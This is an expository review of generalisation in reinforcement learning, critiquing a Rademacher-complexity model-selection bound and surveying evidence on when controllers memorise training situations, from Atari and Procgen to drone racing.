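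The penalty should reflect how much luck could inflate the top score in the policy class. The VC dimension is hard to use because it would have to describe the policies' returns, which depend on unknown physics. Joseph, Velez and Roy instead chose Rademacher complexity, which a learner can estimate from data.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, describe it as the extent to which some function in a class can be correlated with noise. For policies, toss a fair coin for each of the n episodes and write σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Multiply each episode's return by its coin and add up the results. Then find the policy for which this sum is furthest from zero. The complexity is the average over all possible coin tosses:

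Rad(Π) = E[max over π in Π of (2/n) · |σ₁R(π, ξ₁) + … + σₙR(π, ξₙ)|].

With four episodes and returns between −1 and 0, a class might have six policies, each of which scores −1 in a different pair of episodes and 0 in the other two. However the coins fall, at least two of them match, and one policy scores −1 in exactly those two episodes. The sum for that policy has absolute value 2, so the complexity is (2/4) × 2 = 1. If all six policies instead score −0.5 in every episode, choosing among them cannot improve the match with the coins, and the complexity is only 0.375. Every policy in both classes has an average return of −0.5, but the first class has far more ways to fit chance results in particular episodes.

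Bartlett and Mendelson show that one sample and one set of coin tosses are enough to estimate the complexity, though not very precisely when the sample is small. For 30 observations and functions with values between −1 and 1, their theorem guarantees, with about 95 percent confidence, an error below 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. They also warn that the calculation requires searching the whole class, which is hard for most classes of practical interest.

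Joseph, Velez and Roy combine this penalty with their bound for stitched episodes. With N recorded episodes, returns between A and B and a distance term d(π) for the jumps in the stitching, they give

V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − d(π) − 2(B − A) · √(log(1/δ) / 2N) − Ω(Π),

where Ω(Π) = Rad(Π) + √(8 log(2/δ) / N). They state that this holds for every policy in the class with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Within each class, the learner picks the policy with the highest V̂(π) − d(π). It then compares the classes by the whole right-hand side.

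This bound is a very weak guarantee for small samples. For returns between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05 and 30 episodes, the terms that are identical for every class add up to about 2.3, including an allowance for estimating Rad(Π) from data. Two returns can differ by at most 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing those terms to 0.1 takes about 16,000 episodes. But they cancel when the learner compares classes, so the bound could still be a good way to choose one.

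### Does the penalty measure complexity?

The derivation has more serious problems than loose constants. Calculating Rad(Π) requires every policy's return under the same chance events, which recordings don't provide. Joseph, Velez and Roy therefore replace the return from each episode with the policy's overall stitched estimate, less its error terms. For returns between −1 and 0 and Ñ stitched episodes, they arrive at

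Rad(Π) ≥ −2 + E[max over π in Π of (2/Ñ) · |Σ σₙ · (V̂(π) − d(π) − h)|],

where h = 2√(log(1/δ) / 2N) and the sum runs over n from 1 to Ñ. They use the right-hand side to calculate the penalty.

The inequality is in the wrong direction. A safe lower bound on V(π) requires subtracting at least Rad(Π), so it needs an upper bound on the complexity. This formula gives a lower bound, and subtracting that may subtract too little. The formula also often gives a negative number, which is uninformative because Rademacher complexity is never negative. The expectation is roughly 1.6/√Ñ times the largest value of |V̂(π) − d(π) − h| in the class, so the right-hand side is negative unless that value exceeds about 1.25√Ñ.

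The expression also fails to measure how well the class fits noise. The term in brackets doesn't depend on n, so every coin multiplies the same number and no policy can match a pattern in the coins. The sum is that number times the surplus of heads over tails. Without d and h, the formula gives the two classes of six policies the same value, although their true complexities are 1 and 0.375. The formula measures the size of the most extreme value of V̂(π) − d(π) − h. Since returns are negative here, that value belongs to a policy with a very low score or one that strays far from the recorded data.

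A natural fix would be to put each stitched episode's own return inside the sum and add an allowance for the stitching error. But the stitched episodes of different policies would still use different recorded transitions, so the policies would not face the same chance events.

The claim that the bound covers every policy in a class has a further problem. The step that connects the stitched estimate to an ordinary average of episodes uses Hoeffding's inequality for a single policy chosen in advance. The complexity penalty covers the difference between that ordinary average and the true return for all policies at once, but the learner maximises the stitched estimate instead, and the bound doesn't limit how far luck can inflate the highest stitched estimate. Hoeffding's term also divides by the number of recorded episodes, N, although the estimate averages only Ñ stitched episodes. In the experiments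 Ñ was a tenth of N, so the correct term is about three times as large.

These errors invalidate the guarantee, but the method may still work. The faulty penalty can't fall when a class grows, because its maximum is then taken over more policies. It also shrinks as Ñ rises if the other quantities stay roughly the same. A learner that uses it will therefore tend to choose small classes at first and larger ones later, as structural risk minimisation should. Many other penalties would produce the same pattern, so seeing it in an experiment is no evidence for this formula.

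The paper also has several misprints that could mislead anyone implementing it. It has the learner minimise the bound on return, both when choosing the policy and when choosing the class, although the text makes clear that the learner should maximise it. The penalty contains log(2δ) where Bartlett and Mendelson have log(2/δ).

Later papers show what a correct version can look like. *Randomized Policy Optimization for Optimal Stopping* (2022) studies when to stop a random process and collect a reward. It proves that the true reward is at least the sample estimate minus a Rademacher penalty, and derives upper limits on the Rademacher complexity for three ways of restricting the policy's weights. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that limiting the size of a policy's parameters limits the Rademacher complexity of its return, provided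 that small changes in the parameters have limited effects. This supports ordering policy classes by the size of their coefficients, as Joseph, Velez and Roy did.

Other work applies Rademacher complexity to value functions instead of returns. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds the Bellman error, the mismatch between a value function and its Bellman backup. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) and *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) also use Rademacher complexity in their bounds.

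### Three tests against one rival

Joseph, Velez and Roy tested their method on three simulated tasks, with training data from a random policy. Each policy was a weighted sum of radial basis functions, smooth bumps centred on fixed points in the state space:

π(s) = φ₁ · exp(−c(s − s₁)²) + … + φ_M · exp(−c(s − s_M)²).

The learner sets the coefficients φᵢ, which determine how strongly the policy acts near each point. Limiting the size of those coefficients produced the nested classes.

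| Task | Basis functions | Coefficient limits, one per class |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional stabilisation | 4 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 |
| Inverted pendulum | 16 | 0, 50 |
| Intruder monitoring | 16 | 0, 0.1 |

(An earlier passage in the paper says that the experiments used a different arrangement, in which the smallest class forces all the coefficients to be equal. The descriptions of all three tests give limits on size.)

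In the stabilisation task, a point starts at 0 on a line from −1 to 1. At each step it moves by the policy's action, which can be at most 0.5 in either direction, plus random noise between −0.25 and 0.25. The aim is to keep the point near 0. The printed reward is 5|s|, where s is the point's position. This reward grows as the point moves away from 0, so a minus sign is presumably missing.

The pendulum starts upright and has to stay up despite noise. In the monitoring task, a camera that can see to a distance of 0.5 and move by at most 0.1 per step follows an intruder who wanders towards a sensitive location. Here too the printed reward seems to have the wrong sign, since the reward rises as the camera gets further from its target.

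Joseph, Velez and Roy compared their method with only one other learner, which maximised return over the largest policy class. They report that this learner overfitted and performed poorly on all three tasks when data were scarce. Their own method did better early on by choosing a small class, and it moved to larger ones as the data grew. They present the results only as plots, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

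### The advantage of doing nothing

A limit of 0 forces every coefficient to be 0, so the smallest class contains only the policy that always takes the action 0. In the pendulum and monitoring tasks, the only alternative was the full class that the rival used. When the method chose the smallest class, it used the recordings only to decide against fitting a policy to them. Its early advantage on those tasks therefore came from doing nothing, while the rival fitted a policy to too little data.

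In the stabilisation task, a policy that does nothing lets the point drift at random, and after ten steps the point is on average about 0.36 from the centre. The ideal policy cancels each disturbance on the next step and keeps the average distance at 0.125. A policy that pushes the point the wrong way can send it to the edge, at a distance of 1, within a few steps.

For the pendulum, Joseph, Velez and Roy refer readers to the version in Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), *Least-Squares Policy Iteration*. In that version, each step lasts a tenth of a second, and the controller can push with 50 newtons, plus noise of up to 10 newtons in either direction. Random pushing keeps the pendulum up for about 6 steps. A rough calculation from the equations suggests that it would stay up for about a dozen if left alone. A good controller keeps it up for the full 3,000 steps allowed. If the later tests used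 similar settings, the smallest class set a very low standard, and return maximisation still failed to meet it with few episodes.

The largest class also contains the do-nothing policy, so the rival could have chosen it. If the rival's search worked properly, it chose a policy with a higher V̂ but a lower true return than the do-nothing policy, so the estimates must have ranked the two in the wrong order. The loss was therefore at least the difference between the two learners' true returns.

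The paper doesn't establish whether selection bias or systematic stitching error caused the wrong ranking. Random recordings contain few examples of long, successful balancing, so the stitching may have involved large jumps. More episodes would reduce both kinds of error, so the improvement with more data doesn't show which was responsible. The training scores of the chosen policies might have helped to distinguish them, but the paper doesn't report those scores.

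The two methods also differ in more than the choice of class. The structural method subtracts the distance term d(π) when it picks a policy within a class, whereas the other method is described as using only the estimated return. Some of the improvement could therefore come from avoiding policies far from the data, which doesn't require nested classes. Testing a third learner that used the largest class with the distance term would have separated the two effects.

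Only the one-dimensional task tested whether the method can choose sensibly among several nontrivial policy classes. The method picked larger limits as the data grew. The task had only four basis functions and one state variable, so it was a small test of a method meant for policy classes too large for the available data.

Joseph, Velez and Roy compared their method with only one other because, they say, they knew of no other algorithm that made the same assumptions. A comparison with established methods would still be useful. Lagoudakis and Parr had already trained pendulum controllers on random episodes by learning values instead of searching for the policy with the highest estimated return. With 1,000 episodes, their method balanced the pendulum for an average of about 2,850 of the 3,000 steps. Q-learning, a standard value-learning algorithm, came close to 3,000 steps after about 400 episodes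 when it passed through the same data 100 times. Both methods occasionally found excellent policies with as few as 50 episodes.

Seven years after the thesis, *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021) found that researchers still knew relatively little about choosing between model classes when learning from a fixed batch. Scoring the candidates on held-out episodes requires another off-policy estimator, which may have the same problems as the learning algorithm it is meant to check.

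## When do neural-network controllers memorise their training situations?

The controllers that Joseph, Velez and Roy trained had at most 16 weights. A neural network has thousands or millions, which may be enough to store a separate solution for each training situation instead of one rule that works in all of them. Such a network can replay a fixed list of actions, respond to details that only identify the situation, or infer from early rewards which training task it is in.

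### Replaying a fixed sequence of actions

Most controllers are closed-loop, meaning they observe the current state before choosing each action. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an open-loop controller as one that receives no observations and carries out a fixed sequence of actions. In a deterministic simulator with a single start state, the best fixed sequence earns as much as the best closed-loop policy, because the same actions always have the same result.

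In the software that researchers use to run Atari games, most games play out identically whenever the same actions are repeated. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested how well a program could play by storing action sequences. The program, called the Brute, keeps a tree of everything it has tried, follows the best path found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It contains no neural network and has no information about situations it hasn't already met. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN, a standard neural network that learns action values. On Space Invaders the Brute scored 1,432 and DQN 673, but DQN scored much higher on the other three games.

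Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25 percent chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a plan has 20 changes of action, all of them happen on time in only 0.3 percent of episodes. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, while DQN scored 3,123 and 687.

DQN had trained with the sticky actions, so its scores don't show whether a network trained without noise would cope with it. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to answering that. It used an evolutionary algorithm to train networks on 61 Atari games. Networks trained in fully deterministic games did significantly worse when the games included even mild randomness. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic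 games but held up better in the noisy ones.

The same shortcut can work for simulated robots. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) notes that many robot simulators are still fully deterministic. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), action sequences generated from only the first 15 actions, without observing the robot's state, did well in tasks with a periodic gait, such as running and walking. This may not be memorisation, since the same rhythm might work from many starting states.

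Cart-pole tolerates less variation in the starting state. A rough calculation from the standard equations suggests that a sequence of actions that balances the pole perfectly from one start will let it fall after about 50 steps if the pole starts out leaning 0.01 radians further.

### Responding to incidental details

A closed-loop policy can also memorise by reacting to the wrong parts of its observations. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, with rewards for moving forward. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, highlighted the timer, the clouds and the background textures. An agent that could see only the scoreboard and timer still reached the training target of 5,000 points. In a deterministic game, a policy can use the timer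 to track its place in a memorised sequence of actions.

Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. These gains are small next to the 5,000 points earned in training, though the training and test scores aren't directly comparable because the test episodes began at various points within the levels.

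Song and colleagues model the problem by dividing each observation into a part that means the same in every situation and a part that changes between situations. In a minimal version, the state is a number s and the ideal action is −s. The controller observes both s and w·s, where w is +1 in some situations and −1 in others, and it computes

action = k₁·s + k₂·(w·s).

If w = +1 in the only training situation, any weights with k₁ + k₂ = −1 are perfect in training. With k₁ = k₂ = −½, the controller outputs −s in training and 0 whenever w = −1, so it does nothing in half of the new situations. With k₁ = 0 and k₂ = −1, it pushes the wrong way in that half. Adding a training situation with w = −1 rules out both mistakes, because only k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 0 work in both situations.

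Gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't reliably find the right weights by itself. Song and colleagues proved that, in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from random initial weights leaves some of the misleading component in place. In simulations of a longer linear control task, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

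### Recognising a training task from its first rewards

A policy with memory can identify its situation even when the observations don't reveal it. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) gives an example in an appendix. Each task has one state and two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of r₁ and action 2 always gives a reward of r₂, both drawn at random between 0 and 1 when the task is created. An episode lasts T steps, and the policy remembers the rewards it has received during the episode.

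A sensible policy tries each action once and then repeats the better one. The two trials earn 1 in total on average, and the higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the expected return is

1 + (T − 2) · 2/3,

which is 6.33 for T = 10.

The memorising policy also tries each action once, but then looks up the pair of rewards in a list of the training tasks. It repeats the better action if the pair is on the list and the worse one otherwise. For example, if the list contains (0.62, 0.35) but not (0.62, 0.36), the policy chooses action 1 in the training task and action 2 in the new one.

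On the training tasks, this policy earns exactly as much as the sensible one. On new tasks it earns 1 + (T − 2) · 1/3, or 3.67 for T = 10, which is less than the 5 that random choices would earn. More training tasks don't help, because a new pair has zero probability of exactly matching one on the list, however long it is.

Tamar and colleagues point out in a footnote that a policy can do even better in training. No two training tasks share the same r₁, so trying action 1 once identifies the task, and the policy can take the better action from then on. With T = 10, this earns 0.5 + 9 · 2/3 = 6.5 on average, compared with 6.33 for the sensible policy, so maximising training return favours memorising the tasks.

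The training score doesn't depend on what the memorising policy does after an unfamiliar first reward. The policy could try both actions and keep the better one, earning 6.33 on new tasks, or keep the worse one and earn 3.67. The example therefore proves that a perfect training score guarantees nothing about new tasks if the policy class is unrestricted, but not that a real network would learn the worst policy. A network usually responds in much the same way to rewards of 0.62 and 0.6201. If it could distinguish only ten levels of reward, there would be 100 possible pairs of rewards, and it would take about 520 random training tasks on average to cover them all.

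Longer episodes can make full coverage impractical. In another of their examples, each task has its own T-digit binary number, which the agent observes one digit at a time with few errors. Only the last action matters, and the right choice can depend on the digits in any way at all. For T = 10 there are 1,024 tasks, and 1,024 random draws miss about 37 percent of them. The training data contain no information about the right action in those tasks, so no learning method could do better there than guess. (Tamar and colleagues go on to show that regularisation gives better guarantees under further assumptions.)

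### Why the best training policy can be wrong for new situations

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that maximising return can lead to the wrong policy even when both candidates are reasonable, unlike the memorising policy above.

In one example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice it reads every training map correctly, so using the map gives a higher training return. If it reads only 80 percent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be the better policy in a new zoo. More practice in the same zoos wouldn't make the robot switch to the windows, because the map works better there.

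The general argument has four steps:

1. A finite set of training situations is consistent with many different environments, which disagree about what to do in new situations.
2. In a new episode, the agent doesn't know which of these environments it is in. The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot isn't sure how to read it.
3. The policy's expected return in the new episode is its average return over the possible environments, weighted by how probable each is given the training data. (This assumes that the probabilities assigned before training were right.)
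4. The policy with the highest average may need to hedge, or to try something and learn from the result. In the training situations, the learner can find the right action by repetition, so it has no reason to learn either habit.

Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an "epistemic POMDP". A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything relevant, and here the missing information is about the environment itself.

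One test of the idea was a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its type. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and the episode ends when it guesses correctly or after 20 attempts. Suppose there are only three types, and the agent should assign them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a new picture.

| Policy | Return on training pictures | Expected return on the new picture |
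|---|---|---|
| Repeats the most likely answer | 0 | −8.0 |
| Guesses at random after the first error | 0 | −1.2 |
| Works down the list from most to least likely | 0 | −0.5 |

A policy with no memory can't work down a list, so its best option is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This gives an expected return of about −1.7. After training on 10,000 pictures, DQN followed the policy in the first row, repeating any wrong answer until time ran out. Versions that guessed at random after an error or used elimination performed equally well in training and did better on new pictures.

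This may also explain why Keshari's Miner networks did much better on new levels when they chose their actions partly at random. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that a partly random policy can still do arbitrarily badly if its amount of randomness doesn't reflect how uncertain it should be.

A policy can also choose the best action in most situations and still earn less than one that acts at random. In an example adapted from one of their proofs, one action earns 1 per step in 99 percent of situations and loses 199 in the rest, while the alternative always earns 0. Always taking the first action is optimal in 99 percent of situations, but it averages −1 per step, compared with −0.5 for choosing between the two at random. A sample of 50 situations has about a 60 percent chance of including none where the first action loses.

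### How many start seeds were enough?

In an early controlled test of how many training situations a network needs, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained controllers on 1 to 100 seeds and tested each one on 100 other seeds, averaging over five runs. The tasks included Acrobot, in which the controller must swing a two-link pendulum upwards; Reacher, in which a two-link arm moves to a target point; and Thrower, in which an arm throws a ball into a box. In Reacher and Thrower, the seed also sets the position of the target or box.

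| Task and observation | Training seeds at which the gap closed | Test return with 1, 5 and 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 6 numbers | about 10 | −130, −95, −108 |
| Acrobot, pixels | about 10 | −128, −87, −84 |
| Cart-pole, 4 numbers | no gap seen | 90, 106, 122 |
| Cart-pole, pixels | clear gap, closing point not stated | 19, 23, 22 |
| Reacher, 11 numbers | no gap seen | −11, −14, −11 |
| Thrower, 23 numbers | 5 | −99, −52, −50 |

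So a handful of starts was often enough, perhaps partly because the learners explored.

Two of the results are harder to interpret because the controllers' test returns were no better than those of very simple behaviour. The cart-pole controllers that took pixels as input scored about 20 on new starts, roughly what random pushing earns, however many seeds they had trained on. Training on more seeds therefore didn't teach them to balance the pole from new starts. In the standard version of Reacher, an arm that never moves would get a return of about −12, by a rough calculation. The controllers scored about the same, so the absence of a gap may mean only that they had learned little.

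Zhang and colleagues found that several changes widened the gap. When they gave Thrower five boxes and a number indicating the correct one, the controllers still overfitted with 100 seeds. With one seed, the test return rose slightly and then fell as training continued. Training the networks to also predict the next state and reward produced a gap in Reacher and widened the one in Thrower. They also built a task in which an agent uncovers a hidden picture piece by piece and names what it shows. The gap remained even with 10,000 training pictures of handwritten digits.

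Researchers tested directly for memorisation by multiplying the reward in randomly chosen regions of the state space by random numbers, which differed from seed to seed. With one training seed, the cart-pole and Thrower controllers learned these meaningless rewards. With 100 seeds, the controllers had too many to memorise and mostly learned the true reward until the researchers had randomised it in every region.

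Controllers that could handle new starting conditions were still not robust to noise. When Zhang and colleagues added strong noise to the observations in Thrower, the return of controllers trained on five seeds fell from −52 to −106, close to the −115 of controllers trained on one seed.

### Drones that memorised a race track

Memorisation also occurs in much more capable controllers. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained simulated drones to race through a series of gates. At each step, the controller received 40 numbers describing the drone's orientation, motion and last action, and the positions of the next two gates. The test set had 40 unseen tracks, nine designed by people and 31 by a track generator. Each policy flew every track 25 times, from start positions that varied by up to 0.8 metres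 horizontally and 0.6 metres vertically.

Policies trained on a single track had a success rate of 0.0 percent on unseen tracks. An earlier method that adapts the track layout during training reached 2.4 percent. The new policy, trained on many tracks, reached 69.8 percent, and a version that used camera images reached 60.8 percent.

A success rate of zero doesn't by itself prove memorisation, because a single track may not teach the manoeuvres that other tracks require. Two further tests address this. Green and colleagues took a policy trained on a figure-of-eight track and added a gate on the path it already flew. The drone passed through the extra gate, then became unstable and crashed, although it had no need to change course. Another policy wrongly turned right at the first gate of an unseen track, the same direction as the first turn on its training track.

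Green and colleagues conclude that the single-track policies had effectively memorised one trajectory. The two tests fit that explanation well, but they are demonstrations and don't measure how often such failures occur. The policies seem to have learned which manoeuvre followed each familiar observation on their own track. They weren't replaying actions blindly, since the extra gate changed only what the drone observed.

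On the tracks they were trained on, the specialists were faster than the many-track policy. Their lap times were on average 14.5 percent shorter across the four tracks used for comparison.

Green and colleagues scored generalisation by taking 1 divided by the fastest lap time in seconds, counting failures as 0 and averaging over the test tracks. Several training changes improved this score:

- **Training on 96 tracks in parallel.** When they instead trained a policy on four tracks one after another, its success on each earlier track fell to zero after the switch.
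- **Generating flyable tracks.** They drew a smooth closed curve through random points and placed gates along it. The best score was 0.165, compared with 0.081 when they placed the gates entirely at random.
- **Replacing a track once its reward stopped changing.** Without any penalty on large weights, this raised the score from 0.100 to about 0.111, whereas replacing tracks at random times lowered it slightly.
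- **Penalising large weights.** A small penalty seems to account for most of the remaining rise to 0.165, but larger ones reduced the score or made training unstable.

Part of the track generator's benefit may come from the test set, since the same method produced 31 of the 40 test tracks. However, the many-track policy also successfully flew a real drone through all four comparison tracks, which people had designed.

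Adding a memory to the network lowered the score by 13 percent. In racing, the first serious mistake usually ends in a crash, so the policy has little chance to try something else. The result therefore need not conflict with Ghosh and colleagues' argument, which implies that a policy should often use what it has learned earlier in the episode.

### Start states, noise and observations

In these studies, controllers tended to memorise when there were few training situations, little randomness during episodes and a lot of irrelevant detail in the observations. The evidence is most consistent for the number of situations, and it extends to large pretrained robot controllers. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) took a general-purpose controller that follows written commands and trained it further to pick up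 objects in simulated homes. Training on one task reduced its success with unseen objects. With 144 tasks, the best method raised success by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes and 39 points with unseen objects.

The controller practised each task for the same number of episodes, so training on 144 tasks also gave it 144 times as much data as training on one. The kind of variety mattered too. Practising with one object in 16 scenes hardly improved success with unseen objects, whereas practising with more objects, in one scene each, improved success with both unseen objects and unseen scenes. Korniak and colleagues suggest that new objects require new ways of gripping, while new scenes mostly change what the robot sees.

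Random start states don't replace randomness during the episode. Machado and colleagues point out that programs like the Brute still do well when a game begins from one of several fixed starts, because the rest of each episode is deterministic. With sticky actions, the policy has to keep reacting to what happens during the episode.

The evidence on rich observations is more mixed. The Sonic and linear-control experiments show that irrelevant inputs can cause a generalisation gap, and cart-pole controllers overfitted when given pixels but not when given four numbers. But in Acrobot the gap closed at about ten seeds with either pixels or numbers, and the single-track drones memorised their course from only 40 numbers, nearly all relevant to flying it.

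## How does the gap change with more levels and larger networks?

Procedurally generated games give the cleanest measurements of how many training levels a network needs. A program turns each seed into a level, so an experimenter can train on exactly 100 or 16,000 levels and then draw test levels from the same generator. A lower test score can't come from a change of source, as it might with hand-made levels such as those of Sonic. The experimenter can also generate a new level for every episode, so that memorising levels doesn't help, and use that run as a baseline for the others.

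### From one level to 100,000

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, first trained an agent on a single human-designed level of their version of Zelda. The player fetches a key and leaves through a door while avoiding enemies. After 60 million steps, the agent averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on that level. On generated levels, it averaged 0.28 at medium difficulty, where random play earned 0.38, and 0.51 at full difficulty, where random play earned 0.22.

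Training on four human-designed levels raised the score on a fifth to 1.91 out of 8. Agents that got a new full-difficulty level in every episode averaged 3.56 out of 6.87 on unseen levels of the same kind, but scored between −0.62 and 2.88 on the five human-designed levels. Unlimited training levels remove the gap on new levels from the same source, but they don't prepare the agent for levels from a different source.

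CoinRun was the first of these games to be tested with exact numbers of training levels over a wide range. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and only the coin earns a reward. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), every agent trained for 256 million steps, whether it had 100 levels, 16,000 or an unlimited supply. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a network with 3 convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) and for a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN.

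| Training levels | Shallow network, training levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deep network, training levels | Deep network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the shallow network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Agents trained on unlimited levels encountered about 2 million of them, or one every 128 steps. At that rate, an agent trained on 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times but still failed on a third of new levels.

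The number of training levels needed to close the gap varied by game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of those mazes and 87 percent of new ones. The gap fell to about 1 percentage point only when agents were trained on 64,000 mazes.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Procgen suite and trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each of its 16 games. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In a separate test, agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only when they succeeded, much as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they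 had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In NetHack, a dungeon game with more than 50 levels, the gap became narrow at about 1,000 training seeds. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, tested agents on 100 held-out seeds and found that test performance rose with each increase in training seeds. They conclude that 1,000 seeds give enough variety to make memorisation infeasible. But one NetHack seed generates a whole dungeon, so it isn't comparable to one CoinRun level. The agents also saw little of each dungeon. In the main experiments, which used unlimited seeds, the most successful type of character reached about the fifth level on average.

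### Why training scores can rise with more levels

More training situations should make a high training score harder to get. Muratore and colleagues proved that the best attainable average score over n situations can, in expectation, only fall as n grows. In several of these games, however, the training score rose as training levels were added, most clearly in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins per level, in which agents trained for 2 billion steps.

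| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The proof applies to the best policy in the class, which these agents didn't find. The network trained on unlimited levels scores about 15.9 on a new level, so it would also average about 15.9 on a random set of 1,600. The agent trained on 1,600 levels had an identical network but scored only 10.4 on them, at least 5.5 points below the best policy that network could represent.

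That shortfall is an optimisation failure, which the earlier algebra separates from the gap. At 6,400 levels the gap is only 0.3 points, but the agent scores 4.5 points lower on new levels than an agent trained on unlimited levels. Judging by the gap alone, one would wrongly conclude that 6,400 levels were enough.

Cobbe and colleagues explain the rise by an "implicit curriculum". Some generated levels happen to be easy, and what the agent learns there helps it to get its first rewards on harder ones. A larger set has more of these stepping stones. They didn't test the explanation directly, but two other results fit it. In eight Procgen games, agents trained on a single hand-picked hard level earned nothing at all in 200 million steps, because early random play there almost never reaches a reward. And in Frogs, a road-crossing game, the agents that Justesen and colleagues trained at full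 difficulty almost never won. When the generator instead started with easy levels and made them harder after each win, agents won 57 percent of full-difficulty test levels. (The same method did worse than fixed difficulty in two other games, where the agents never progressed to the hardest levels.)

### Do larger networks overfit more?

On CoinRun, the deep network had a smaller gap than the shallow one with 500 training levels (19 points against 27) and with 4,000 (2 against 12). With 100 levels, the two did equally well on new levels. These results seem to contradict the idea that larger networks should have larger gaps because a more flexible policy class contains more policies that do well on the training levels by luck.

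A rough count from their standard layouts gives the deep and shallow networks about 600,000 weights each, most of them in a single layer after the convolutions. The deep network has 15 convolutional layers instead of 3, with shortcuts that carry information past some of them. The result therefore provides evidence about how to arrange the weights, but little about how many to use.

Two other experiments varied the number of weights. In CoinRun, a version of the deep network with more layers and twice the width did better still on new levels after training on 500, but further increases in size helped less. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width, which multiplies the number of weights by roughly 4 and 16. After training on 500 levels of each game, the wider networks did better on new levels. The shallow network almost completely failed to train, so the bigger networks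 probably did better partly because they were easier to optimise.

Küttler and colleagues tried five sizes for the last hidden layer of a network trained to play NetHack. Larger layers raised the return when the task was to maximise the game score, but not when it was to find the staircase to the next level. The researchers plotted only returns, so the experiment doesn't show whether layer size changed the gap.

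Larger networks do not always narrow the gap. With very little data, the gap doubled in a much larger network in the artificial task of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and Arnob and colleagues got better controllers by deleting most of the weights. In CoinRun, too, the better network had no advantage when there were only 100 levels. Larger or deeper networks may help only when the training situations are varied enough to reward a general rule, but none of these experiments varied size and data together in a way that would settle this.

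### What a parameter count leaves out

The number of weights can overstate how many policies a class contains. A controller that multiplies its input s by w₁, then w₂, and so on up to w₁₀₀ has a hundred weights, but it can represent only the same policies as a controller with the single weight k = w₁ · w₂ · … · w₁₀₀.

Even when extra weights add policies, training reaches some policies easily and others practically never, because it starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. Every policy in the class loosens the union bound, including those that training would never find.

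Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, tried to measure this preference for simple functions. They fed a grid of inputs to an untrained network and split its output into waves of different frequencies. If f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k, the complexity of the network's function f is the average frequency,

c(f) = Σ k · f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k).

A function with 90 percent of its strength at frequency 1 and 10 percent at frequency 10 has a complexity, c(f), of 1.9. If the percentages are swapped, the complexity is 9.1. The simplicity score is 1/c(f), averaged over 100 random sets of initial weights.

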